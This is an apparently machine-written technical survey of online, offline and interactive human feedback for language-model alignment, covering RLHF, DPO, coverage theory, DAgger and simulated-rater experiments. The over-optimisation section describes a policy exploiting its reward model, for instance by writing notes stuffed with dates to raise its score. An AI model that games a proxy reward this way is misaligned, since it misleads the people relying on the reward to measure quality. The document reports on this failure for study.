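# Online, offline and interactive human feedback for aligning AI systems

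## What online, offline and interactive feedback mean

In AI training, human feedback is information from people about how good a system's outputs are, which developers use to change how the system behaves. The best-known way to use it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. A language model that has only learned to predict the next piece of text does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) includes an example in which one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, received an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with unrelated scraps of web text. A model with further training, including RLHF, answered in two plain sentences.

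For some tasks, such as arithmetic, a program can check the answer, and developers increasingly train on such checks without asking people at all. No comparable check exists for the tone of a letter or the usefulness of advice, so people have to judge these. Their judgements can reach the model in three ways, called feedback channels. In online feedback, people judge the current model's outputs during training, and developers update the model before the next judgements. In offline feedback, training uses a fixed store of judgements or conversations gathered earlier. In interactive supervision, a person and the model exchange several messages about a task or its outcome, and each reply shapes what comes next.

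### One prompt, three channels

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write a note telling the landlord that the boiler has broken. Answer A is three sentences long and includes when the boiler stopped and a request for a repair this week. Answer B is friendly and a page long, but contains no request. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output. Any particular note has a tiny probability because so many notes are possible, but training can still make A more likely and B less likely.

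In the online channel, the policy writes both notes today and a rater picks A. This produces a preference pair, which consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a record of which one the rater preferred. Developers adjust the policy based on that choice, and the adjusted policy writes the next notes to be judged. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives a strict version of this loop, in which the policy that writes the outputs in each round reflects all the judgements from earlier rounds. If the adjusted policy begins to write notes so short that they sound rude, a rater will see them in the next round and can mark them down.

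Offline, the same pair is saved to a file, and a different team may train a different model on it a year later. The new policy learns that A beats B, although it might never have written anything like either. If its notes become rude, the file can't correct this, because no rater has seen them. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* formally defines the offline setting as one where every comparison is between outputs of the starting policy, and the model being trained has no influence on the data. Real datasets are more mixed. In *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) list HH-RLHF, which has 170,000 chats in which a person marked the better of two AI replies, and SHP, which has 385,000 human preferences among responses written by people. How much it matters that stored outputs differ from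 the policy's own depends on coverage, which is discussed with the theory.

In the interactive channel, the tenant receives B and replies that it is too long and should ask for a plumber by Friday. The model revises the note, the tenant points out that the date is wrong, and the model corrects it. The tenant then copies the note and leaves. The tenant's replies include reasons and corrections, so they contain more information than the single bit in the rater's choice. Copying the note is implicit feedback, which is a judgement that a developer can infer from behaviour without a rating.

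None of this trains the model by itself. The second draft was better because the model's input now included the tenant's complaint, but the model's parameters didn't change. The conversation becomes a feedback channel only when developers use it in training, which they may do at once or months later from a log. If they use it later, the feedback is offline for them, even though the exchange was interactive for the tenant.

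### From a choice to a score

The rater's choice shows that A is better than B, but not by how much, and it doesn't cover the other notes the policy might write. Developers therefore often train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score outputs in the rater's place. They usually build it by adding a small layer to a copy of the language model so that it outputs a single number for each prompt and answer.

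To connect scores with choices they mostly rely on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. With r(A) and r(B) for the two scores, the Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that a rater prefers A as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. That chance rises to 73% if A scores one point higher, 88% if it scores two points higher and 95% if it scores three points higher. If A scores one point lower, it falls to 27%. Adding ten points to both notes' scores changes nothing because only the gap matters, so a score has no meaning on its own. For the same reason, we can't tell from the comparisons whether a good boiler note deserves a higher score than a good poem.

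Training pushes the scores towards the choices that raters made. For each pair, the developers compute a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A and the reward model scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31. If the model scores A one point below B, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the scores further.

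The formula assumes that everyone judges quality on the same scale and that disagreement is noise. Yet some tenants would want the friendly page. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that methods which assume uniform preferences tend to pull the model towards the majority's taste. Collecting new judgements does not fix this, because a developer can still pool the choices of people who want different things.

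### Training the policy, with a reward model or without one

In standard RLHF the policy now writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers do not let the policy chase the score freely. They maximise

average score − β × KL divergence

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as, the reference model. To compute it, one takes an answer that the policy has written, finds the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and averages over many answers. If the two models give identical probabilities, the result is zero. If A and B were the only possible notes, and training had moved the policy from an even split to 80% and 20%, it would be 0.19.

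The number β sets the penalty for moving away from the original policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution to this problem, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(score/β). Suppose again that the original policy is evenly split between A and B, and that A scores one point higher. At β = 1, the best policy writes A 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, it favours A by about 22,000 to one, so a low penalty turns a small difference in the reward model's scores into near-certainty.

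Over-optimisation is training a policy past the point where a higher score from the reward model, which stands in for human judgement, still means better outputs. For example, if raters preferred notes with a date in them, the reward model may give high marks to a note stuffed with dates, and a policy trained to raise its score will learn to write such notes. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to training the reward model on a fixed set of comparisons while the outputs it has to score keep changing as the policy trains.

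Lambert describes a 2022 test of this by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. They split a set of preference data in half and fitted a reward model to each half, then trained the policy on the first model and used the second as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model no longer came with gains on the second. The check is probably lenient, because both halves came from the same set of judgements, and any mistake that the raters made throughout would have passed into both reward models. Lambert thinks that over-optimisation is unavoidable in RLHF, because the reward that developers maximise is a learned approximation. A higher β slows it but requires more training steps.

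Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. They turned the exact solution around. If a policy's probabilities follow from a set of scores, then the scores can be read back from the probabilities: apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, so the leftover term cancels. Writing π for the policy, π₀ for the reference model and σ(z) for 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the loss for a pair in which the rater preferred A is

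DPO loss = −log σ( β · log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β · log(π(B)/π₀(B)) )

The term with A measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred note, and the loss falls as that probability rises. The term with B measures the same change for the rejected note but is subtracted, so the loss falls as B becomes less likely. At the start of training, both terms are zero and the loss is 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of A and halving that of B lowers the loss to 0.626.

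How much a pair changes the policy depends on how badly the policy's implied scores misorder it, so a pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little effect. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

The loss depends only on the margin between the two notes, so it can stay the same while both become less likely. If A falls to half its starting probability and B to an eighth, the loss is again exactly 0.626, and the probability they lost has gone to notes outside the pair. Lambert reports that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in this way, and that the practical effect is not well understood. In the offline channel, nobody has judged the notes that gained probability, but a rater comparing fresh outputs might see them.

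### What the word "online" runs together

Papers disagree about whether standard RLHF is online or offline. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) calls the original RLHF online because it trains on samples from the policy, and *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) also uses "online" for a reward model followed by PPO. By contrast, *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023) classifies PPO-based training on human preferences as offline reinforcement learning, and *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) treats the standard problem as offline because it begins with a fixed set of preferences. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reserves "online" for systems that gather human preferences in real time on newly generated outputs. Most of these papers describe the same procedure, but their labels differ because they use "online" to answer three separate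 questions.

One distinction is which model produced the outputs being judged. Outputs sampled from the current policy are on-policy data, and those from an older or different model are off-policy. Gao and colleagues point out that even data from the policy's own starting version count as off-policy once training has changed the policy. Semi-online training falls between the two, using outputs from a copy of the policy that developers update only periodically.

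Another distinction is whether a person judges those outputs during training or a learned model does so instead. Gao and colleagues call training online whenever the source of preferences, or an approximation of it, can judge outputs during training. That definition is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but in a comparison of human feedback it obscures whether people are doing the judging, since a frozen reward model would qualify. Such a model can score a million new boiler notes overnight, but anything it reflects of human preferences comes from comparisons people made before the run began.

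The last distinction is whether the exchange continues. A rater picks A and moves on to another prompt, while the tenant comes back with a complaint about the next draft. Interactive supervision, as defined here, needs several messages. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) use "interactive" more loosely, for feedback on what a system does as opposed to demonstrations of what it should do. They look for arrangements in which the system need not wait for the person and the person need not always be present. In their sense, a single click to choose between two video clips of a robot would count as interactive.

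With the three questions apart, common arrangements sort as follows.

| Arrangement | Whose outputs? | Who judges during training? | Does the exchange continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters compare fresh outputs between updates | The current policy's | People | No |
| DPO on stored comparisons | Usually an older or different model's | Nobody; the verdicts are already on file | No |
| Standard RLHF with a frozen reward model | The current policy's | The reward model | No |
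| DPO on fresh outputs with an AI judge | The current policy's | Another model | No |
| Training while a user corrects successive drafts | The current policy's | The user | Yes |
| Training on logged conversations | Usually an older model's | Nobody; the replies are already on file | Only before training |

Standard RLHF thus samples on-policy but uses offline human feedback, mainly because of cost. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023), a person would ideally respond to every output during training, but this is usually too expensive, so developers gather a dataset of preferences beforehand. They can bring the feedback closer to online by pausing training, having people compare outputs from the improved policy, and refitting the reward model before continuing.

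This distinction affects how to interpret much of the evidence. An experiment that compares "online RLHF" with "offline DPO" may give both methods the same stored human comparisons. If RLHF performs better, the result may reflect the benefit of training on the policy's own outputs or of using a separate reward model. It doesn't show whether new human judgements would have helped, because neither method received any.

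The choice of algorithm also doesn't determine whether feedback is online or offline. Gao and colleagues observe that DPO can run online if something can judge new pairs of responses as the policy produces them. The variants that Liu and colleagues collect include one that uses a language model as the judge and another that combines human labels with labels from a second model, which developers update alongside the policy. A language model that stands in for human raters in an experiment is a simulated rater. It can respond at every step of training, which people rarely can, so much of what researchers know about "online" feedback comes from experiments in which no person gives feedback.

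### Cost, scalability and reliability

In this report, cost means what it takes to obtain judgements and train on them: raters' pay, users' time and patience, computing, and the hours a training run sits idle while people answer. The same judgement can require little of one and a lot of another. For example, the developer pays no wages for a tenant's correction, but the tenant has to read a bad note first.

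A channel is scalable if it can supply a growing number of useful judgements as models, prompts and users multiply, without human work increasing at the same rate. Copies of old comparisons and extra scores from a reward model do not count as useful, even though they can be produced without limit, because they add nothing new about what people want.

Human feedback can be reliable in two ways, which a single win rate may not distinguish. The judgements can match what people would conclude after checking an output carefully, and training on them can produce a model whose new outputs people find better. Careful comparisons can be reliable in the first way but not the second once the policy's outputs no longer resemble those the raters saw.

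The evidence includes mathematical results, experiments with simulated or human raters, dialogue studies, conversation logs, reports on deployed products and cost records. A theorem holds only under its assumptions, and simulated raters have only some of the faults of human ones. Logs and product reports cover real users but seldom include a controlled comparison.

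## What theory predicts about the three channels

The earliest result below concerns demonstrations, a simpler kind of feedback than a choice between two answers. In imitation learning, a learner copies how an expert performs a task. The learner can train offline on recorded demonstrations, or it can train online by attempting the task itself and having the expert supply the right action for each situation it reached.

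### Copying an expert

Suppose a learner copies a driver, and picks a different action from the driver's 0.1% of the time on the stretches of road in the demonstrations. Its first mistake may put the car somewhere the driver never went, and the demonstrations don't show how to steer from there. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case. If the task has T steps, each with a loss of at most 1, and the learner's error rate in the expert's situations is ε, its total loss can exceed the expert's by T²ε. Over 100 steps, that is 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only one step.

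Some simple tasks come close to this. Suppose a model writes a string of symbols, and one slip makes every later symbol wrong until a second slip happens to undo it. The expected number of mistakes is then

T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε)

which is a formula that Ross and colleagues take from earlier work by Kääriäinen. At ε = 0.001 it gives 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes.

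Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then drives, and the expert records what they would have done in every situation it reached. The developers add these labels to the training data, retrain the learner on all of it and repeat the cycle. The extra cost is now about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can steer back onto the road right away, u is about 1 and the extra cost is 0.1. If one wrong turn ruins the rest of the drive, u can be as high as 100 and the bound returns to 10.

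The ε in this second bound is also different, because it is the lowest error rate that any available policy can reach on all the situations collected, including those the learner reached through its own mistakes, which may be harder to get right. The expert's work also grows, because the number of rounds the theorem needs rises roughly in proportion to uT, and the expert has to label every step of every round.

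Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, dispute how much of this gap is real. They analyse a learner that never queries the expert and maximises the probability of the expert's recorded actions, as language models do when they learn to predict text. They count errors by the sequence instead of by the step. If a sequence is worth at most R points, and the learner departs from the expert at least once in a fraction ρ of sequences, it loses at most ρR points on average. They prove that ρ shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations and doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. With 100 steps worth a point each and ρ at 0.001, the average loss is at most 0.1 points.

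The two results are compatible. An error rate of 0.1% at each step lets the learner depart from the expert in almost 10% of 100-step sequences, and 10% of 100 points is 10. Foster and colleagues show that a learner trained in their way need not go wrong so often, under three conditions:

- The expert always takes the same action in the same situation.
- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do.
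- The policies the learner can represent include the expert's own.

Under these conditions they also prove a lower limit on the loss that applies to online methods too, so no online method can do better in every case. If the expert's choices vary, as a human writer's do, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length, and querying the expert doesn't remove that growth in general.

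The third condition is the least plausible for human writing, and Foster and colleagues mostly leave the case where it fails to later work. But they do construct a two-step task in which the expert's first move is very complicated and the correction at the second step is simple. An offline learner has to master the first move, whereas DAgger can get it wrong and learn the correction from a few episodes. In their experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator noticeably worse. Longer tasks did make it worse at closing brackets in the right order, because longer strings required a more complicated expert.

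Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) raise a further doubt about online correction for language models in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. A language model normally can't take back a word it has written. If it opens a note to the landlord with an insult, it can make the rest of the note polite, but the insult stays. The usual argument for online correction, that the learner finds out how to recover from its mistakes as a driver steers back onto the road, may therefore not apply.

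### What stored comparisons leave open

Preference data have a similar weakness, since the trained policy may write answers that no rater compared. Coverage is the extent to which the stored data include the kinds of output the policy may produce. Suppose there is a third boiler note, C, that threatens the landlord, in addition to A (the short request) and B (the friendly page). The starting policy writes A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time, and every stored comparison is between A and B. If raters chose A in 75% of these comparisons, then at β = 1 DPO fits their choices best when the trained policy is three times as likely to write A as B. Many policies meet this condition, including the two below.

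| | Starting policy | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 49% | 73.5% | 3% |
| Note B | 49% | 24.5% | 1% |
| Note C | 2% | 2% | 96% |
| DPO loss when the rater chose A | 0.693 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| KL divergence from the starting policy | 0 | 0.13 | 3.59 |

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between A and B, so it is the same for both policies, whichever note the rater chose. The loss on the stored comparisons therefore does not penalize a policy for writing threats 96% of the time, though training may never arrive at such a policy.

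*The Importance of Online Data* gives a more extreme version, in which the starting policy never writes the third answer. DPO can then fit the covered answers almost perfectly and still return a policy whose KL divergence is infinite. To rule this out, DPO needs global coverage, which means no possible policy makes any answer more than a fixed number of times as probable as the starting policy does. In the boiler example that number is 50, because a policy that always wrote C would raise C's probability from 2% to 100%. The guarantee on DPO's performance weakens in proportion to this number, which can be enormous for page-long answers because most of them have a tiny starting probability.

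Online RLHF needs less coverage from its data. It estimates the KL divergence from the policy's own samples, so it penalizes a policy that has begun to write threats. If the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence can't exceed 2R/β, and the data only have to cover policies within that limit. With R = 1 and β = 1 in the example, the limit is 2, which excludes Policy 2. Even if the reward model wrongly gave C the highest possible score, the best policy would write it only about 5% of the time.

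That protection depends heavily on β. At β = 0.1, the same scores would lead the best policy to write C about 79% of the time. It also depends on the scores having a limit, because online RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model could give C an unlimited score. Developers commonly clip or normalise scores during training, however.

Hybrid preference optimisation, or HyPO, follows from this analysis. It applies the DPO loss to the stored pairs and has the current policy write fresh answers, which nobody has to label because they are used only to measure and penalise the KL divergence. In a test on summarising Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 50.5%. It still did worse than PPO, so missing coverage is probably not the only problem with offline training.

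The three-answer example also treats the notes as unrelated, but for a language model they are related. If the model has learned from A and B that tenants prefer polite requests, that may lower the probability of C even if no rater has seen C. *The Importance of Online Data* includes a small simulation with 100 answers described by 16 shared features, where only 50 of the answers were compared. Both DPO and online training correctly raised the probability of the best answer, which was not among the 50. In a second simulation, the answers had no features in common, and DPO raised the average probability of the unseen answers although some of them were bad. The size of the danger described by the theorem therefore depends in practice on how well the model generalises.

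### More samples without more judgements

Standard RLHF's advantage over DPO is harder to explain, because both methods learn from the same stored comparisons. Scoring new samples with the reward model adds no human judgements. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, passing the comparisons through a reward model can lose information about what people want but can't add any.

Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and direct training on the comparisons end with the same policy if the reward models and the policies can represent exactly the same set of scores and training finds the best solution in each case. This holds however few the comparisons are and however poor their coverage. In their summarisation experiments, however, online DPO beat offline DPO by about 10 to 12 percentage points. Both versions used the same starting model, human data and number of training steps, and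 differed only in their pairs. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became the new pair.

They then tested several explanations for the online advantage. Nearly tripling the training data with extra prompts barely changed the result, which counts against the idea that more samples make the search easier. The advantage also survived when all the data came from a single model, so it can't come only from reward models benefiting more than policies from varied data. Coverage can't explain the whole gap either, since both versions had the same penalty for moving away from the model that wrote their data. Reward models generalised better to new summaries than the scores implied by DPO, but they were already better on summaries like those in the training data, and that difference also needed an explanation.

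The remaining explanation is that checking can be easier than writing. For example, learning to check whether a boiler note contains a date and a request is simpler than learning to write a good one. If so, limited data are enough to learn a fairly simple checker, and reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that do well by that checker. Direct training on the comparisons has to search among all policies, including many that no simple checker would favour. The samples help compute what follows from the simple checker, but they add no information about people.

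The online advantage should therefore disappear on tasks where checking is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two such tasks. When the model had to write two-word summaries, online training gained at most about one percentage point. When they scored summaries by word overlap with a particular human-written summary, it gained nothing. Judging a summary by that score requires knowing the human-written one, and anyone who knows it could copy it out.

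The second test, which used overlap, is more convincing because it kept the summaries at full length. Two-word summaries leave far fewer possible answers, so stored data might cover them better, and coverage could also explain the result of that test. Swamy and colleagues also found that a much smaller reward model was about as good as one of the policy's own size at picking the best of several summaries, which fits the idea that checking summaries is fairly simple. They claim only that they failed to refute their explanation, and their results come from one family of small models and mostly one task.

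Both the proof and the coverage results assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but choices pooled across raters may not. If most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three majorities. A reward model trained on these choices will be wrong about at least one of the pairs, no matter how the policy samples responses.

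### Choosing which questions to ask

New human answers add information, and how much depends on the question. Suppose developers want to find the length, on a scale from 0 to 1, above which a tenant considers a note too long. They can ask about a note of length 0.5, then 0.25 if that is too long or 0.75 if it isn't, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow it to 1/1,024, or just under 0.001. If they ask about random lengths instead, they need roughly 1,000 answers before the nearest tested length on each side of the threshold is about 0.001 away.

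This hundredfold saving assumes perfect answers. If the tenant gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%, and one wrong answer permanently sends the search into the wrong half. The developers can ask each question seven times and go with the majority, which takes 70 answers and gets every step right about 97% of the time. Random questions would also need more answers if some were wrong, so choosing questions still saves a great deal.

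Uncertain taste does more damage than random slips. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people become less consistent as the options become closer in quality, and a search for a threshold soon consists mostly of these close calls. Suppose the tenant calls a note too long 73% of the time when it is 0.05 past the threshold and 95% of the time when it is 0.15 past. Exactly at the threshold, both answers are equally likely. With n answers, the typical error is then about 1/(10√n) if every question falls at the threshold, and about 1/√(20n) if the lengths are random. Reaching an error of 0.001 takes about 10,000 answers in the first case and 50,000 in the second. The saving drops from a hundredfold to fivefold, and ten ideally placed questions would leave a typical error of about 0.03.

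Running a channel online does not guarantee informative questions. Foster and colleagues show this with a task in which one situation would immediately reveal which of two possible experts the learner is copying. The expert never goes there, so recorded demonstrations don't include it. DAgger doesn't go there either, because its learner imitates the expert. A method that deliberately visits the situation identifies the expert after a few episodes. They call the example "somewhat contrived", but the same problem arises with note C. If the policy writes it 2% of the time, raters who compare random samples will rarely see it. Exploratory preference optimisation adds a term to the training objective that favours answers whose quality is still uncertain after earlier comparisons. Raters then have to read some bad notes that an ordinary policy would not have written.

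### When the person is teaching

In interactive supervision, people can choose what to show the learner as well as answer, and they may choose with its reaction in mind. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the human's preferences. Only the human knows them, so the robot has to work them out from what the human does.

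In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. The robot would conclude that the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 but shows the robot that the preference is weak. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

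If the human makes two staples, the final total is 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). If the human makes one of each, the final total is 51 of each, worth 51. The two totals are worth the same when θ is 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the human should make one of each whenever θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. A robot that expects teaching can therefore learn more from the same action than one that assumes people do what they like best. Developers who train on conversations risk mistaking teaching for a literal preference. A tenant who asks for a note to be "much shorter" may be exaggerating to get the model to change it. If so, a developer who takes the request literally will train the model to write notes that are too short.

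Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that watches a human cross a grid and infers which areas are valuable. Across 500 sets of preferences, routes designed to teach led to better inferences than routes that collected the most reward. The robot did best when it assumed the human was somewhat imperfect. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfection it couldn't distinguish between the many preferences that would have produced the same route.

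Solving such games exactly takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human act perfectly rationally. Teaching still emerged in the solutions. In the original model, though, the best solution assumes that the two players agreed beforehand on how to interpret each other's actions, as if a user and a chatbot had already settled what "shorter" means. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic.

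### Tired, changeable and self-interested people

These theorems assume that people do not get tired. A hundred rounds of DAgger on a 100-step task require at least 10,000 labels, and the analysis treats the last label as being as good as the first. Asking a question seven times helps only if the errors are independent. If a tired rater always picks the longer note, they will make the same mistake all seven times, and the majority vote will also be wrong.

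The theory also assumes that people's standards don't change. The teaching game fixes θ at the start, and the preference results assume one true score for each answer. If a tenant first finds a note of length 0.5 too long and later comes to like detailed notes, the halving search never returns to the upper half. Stored comparisons have the same problem, since they may mix old and new standards. Assuming fixed standards probably makes offline feedback look better than it is, because fresh judgements could reflect a change in taste and the models leave out that benefit.

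The theory also assumes that people don't answer strategically for their own ends. The human in the teaching game may depart from the obvious action, but only to help the robot serve a goal they share. In practice, raters paid by the comparison gain from deciding quickly, and a user may mark down a balanced answer to move the model towards one side of an argument. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their game with principal–agent models in economics, where the person doing the work has interests of their own. Those models may describe a paid rater better than a game with one shared payoff does. With such raters, asking more questions, or better-chosen ones, can give a developer a more precise estimate of something other than the raters' real preferences.

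## Experiments with simulated raters

Simulated raters don't tire, change their minds or try to steer the model. This makes them unlike people, but it lets researchers keep the rater's preferences fixed while changing one other thing, such as which model wrote the outputs or how recently they were written.

### One loss, two sources of responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an early experiment of this kind in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used four datasets of comparisons: one of summaries, two of chats that Anthropic collected to study helpfulness and harmlessness, and one from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. For each task they trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters, which takes two responses to a prompt and gives the probability that one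 is better. In place of people, the golden model relabelled the stored pairs and later graded the trained policies.

The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For online training, a smaller preference model first learned from those pairs and then labelled new pairs generated by the current policy. The golden model never labelled these new outputs, so the experiment doesn't test whether fresh human judgements would help.

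Both versions used the same loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO). In the notation of the DPO loss, it is

IPO loss = ( log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) − 1/(2β) )²

The first two terms form the same margin as in DPO. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas the IPO loss is lowest when the margin reaches a target, 1/(2β), and rises beyond it. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so the odds of writing A instead of B should become about 148 times what they were at the start.

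A method can look better because it has moved the policy further from its starting point. Tang and colleagues therefore plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from that starting point. For both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, which is over-optimisation. At the same KL divergence, online training generally did better, and its best policy beat the best offline policy on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. They tried many settings for the offline method but kept a single group of settings for the online one, which gave the offline method an advantage.

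### Five explanations for the gap

Tang and colleagues then tested five possible reasons for the online advantage.

**Coverage.** Online training might do better than offline training because the policy writes a wider range of responses as it changes. One experiment tested this by saving every pair from an online run, shuffling them and training a new policy on them offline. In the original order, the saved pairs would have reproduced the online run almost exactly. In random order, they brought little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where they closed most of the gap with online training. Coverage alone therefore can't explain the results on the other three datasets. The order matters too, because in an online run each pair arrives when the policy is likely to write something similar.

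The stored responses might be too low in quality. Tang and colleagues replaced them with pairs from the final online policy, which was much better, and had the golden model label them. The offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on its starting point.

A policy can also classify which of two responses is preferred, by checking which one training has made relatively more likely. The separate preference model did this more accurately than the policies, with 70–90% accuracy on its training data, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. Its higher accuracy could have given online training better guidance. But among the offline policies, the better classifiers did not write noticeably better responses. Online policies classified the stored pairs less accurately than offline ones, at around 50% or below, but still wrote better responses.

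This result is possible because the margin between two notes can grow while both become less likely, as with DPO. In all of the paper's experiments, the preferred stored responses became less likely over time, and the drop was steepest offline. An offline policy can thus learn to distinguish two stored notes while shifting probability to notes that nobody compared. An online policy trains on notes it is currently likely to write, so changing their probabilities directly changes what users would see.

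**The loss function.** Losses such as IPO make the better response in each pair more likely and the other less likely, and making the other less likely might harm offline training. With a simpler loss that only trains the policy to imitate the better response, the online advantage remained on most datasets but disappeared on the Chatbot Arena data. With this loss, the shuffled online pairs also did about as well as online training, so coverage seems to matter more when the policy only imitates.

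Larger policies might not need fresh outputs. When Tang and colleagues increased the policy from 770 million parameters to 3 billion and then 11 billion, offline training on the shuffled online pairs came much closer to online training on two of three tasks. Ordinary offline training caught up more slowly, and it isn't clear whether it would catch up completely. Coverage may therefore explain more of the gap between online and offline training in large models than in the small ones they tested.

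Using responses close to those of the starting policy did help offline training. Pairing a response from the starting policy with one from early in an online run worked much better than pairing responses from two later stages of that run, even though the later responses were better. At the start of training, the policy can learn more from a flawed response like its own than from two excellent responses it would never write.

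### How fresh the outputs have to be

In the shuffling experiment, slight shuffling of the order did not hurt performance, but heavier shuffling did. This suggests that the outputs don't have to come from the latest policy. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea directly at Meta with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

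The experiments used two copies of the model. One wrote the answers and the other trained on them, and the writing copy was updated to match the trained copy every s training steps. Training is fully online when s = 1. If the writing copy is never updated, all the answers come from the starting model and training is offline. Values in between make training semi-online. In every case, a program or a reward model supplied the judgements.

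Lanchantin and colleagues also compared online DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to a prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight answers to a maths problem are correct and a correct answer scores one point, the average is 0.25. The correct answers then get a signal of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, and training makes the correct ones more likely. DPO uses only two of the answers, and for maths they picked a correct one and a wrong one at random.

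A program checked the maths answers against known solutions. These are the percentages correct on three sets of test problems:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
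| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

The online and semi-online results are too close to rank, especially on AMC23, where the standard errors are four to seven points. Offline DPO was clearly behind on the other two tests. Some of that gap could come from the reference model, which the offline run kept unchanged while the semi-online and online DPO runs replaced theirs during training. Without the replacement, online DPO tended to collapse into very short answers.

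The instruction-following experiment doesn't have this problem, because all the DPO runs kept the original reference model. Lanchantin and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and scored the answers with the reward model Athene-RM-8B. DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. Two versions of GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with those of a baseline model on two tests, ArenaHard and AlpacaEval, the second of which adjusts for answer length.

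| Training | AlpacaEval (GPT-4-1106) | ArenaHard (GPT-4-1106) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4o) | ArenaHard (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
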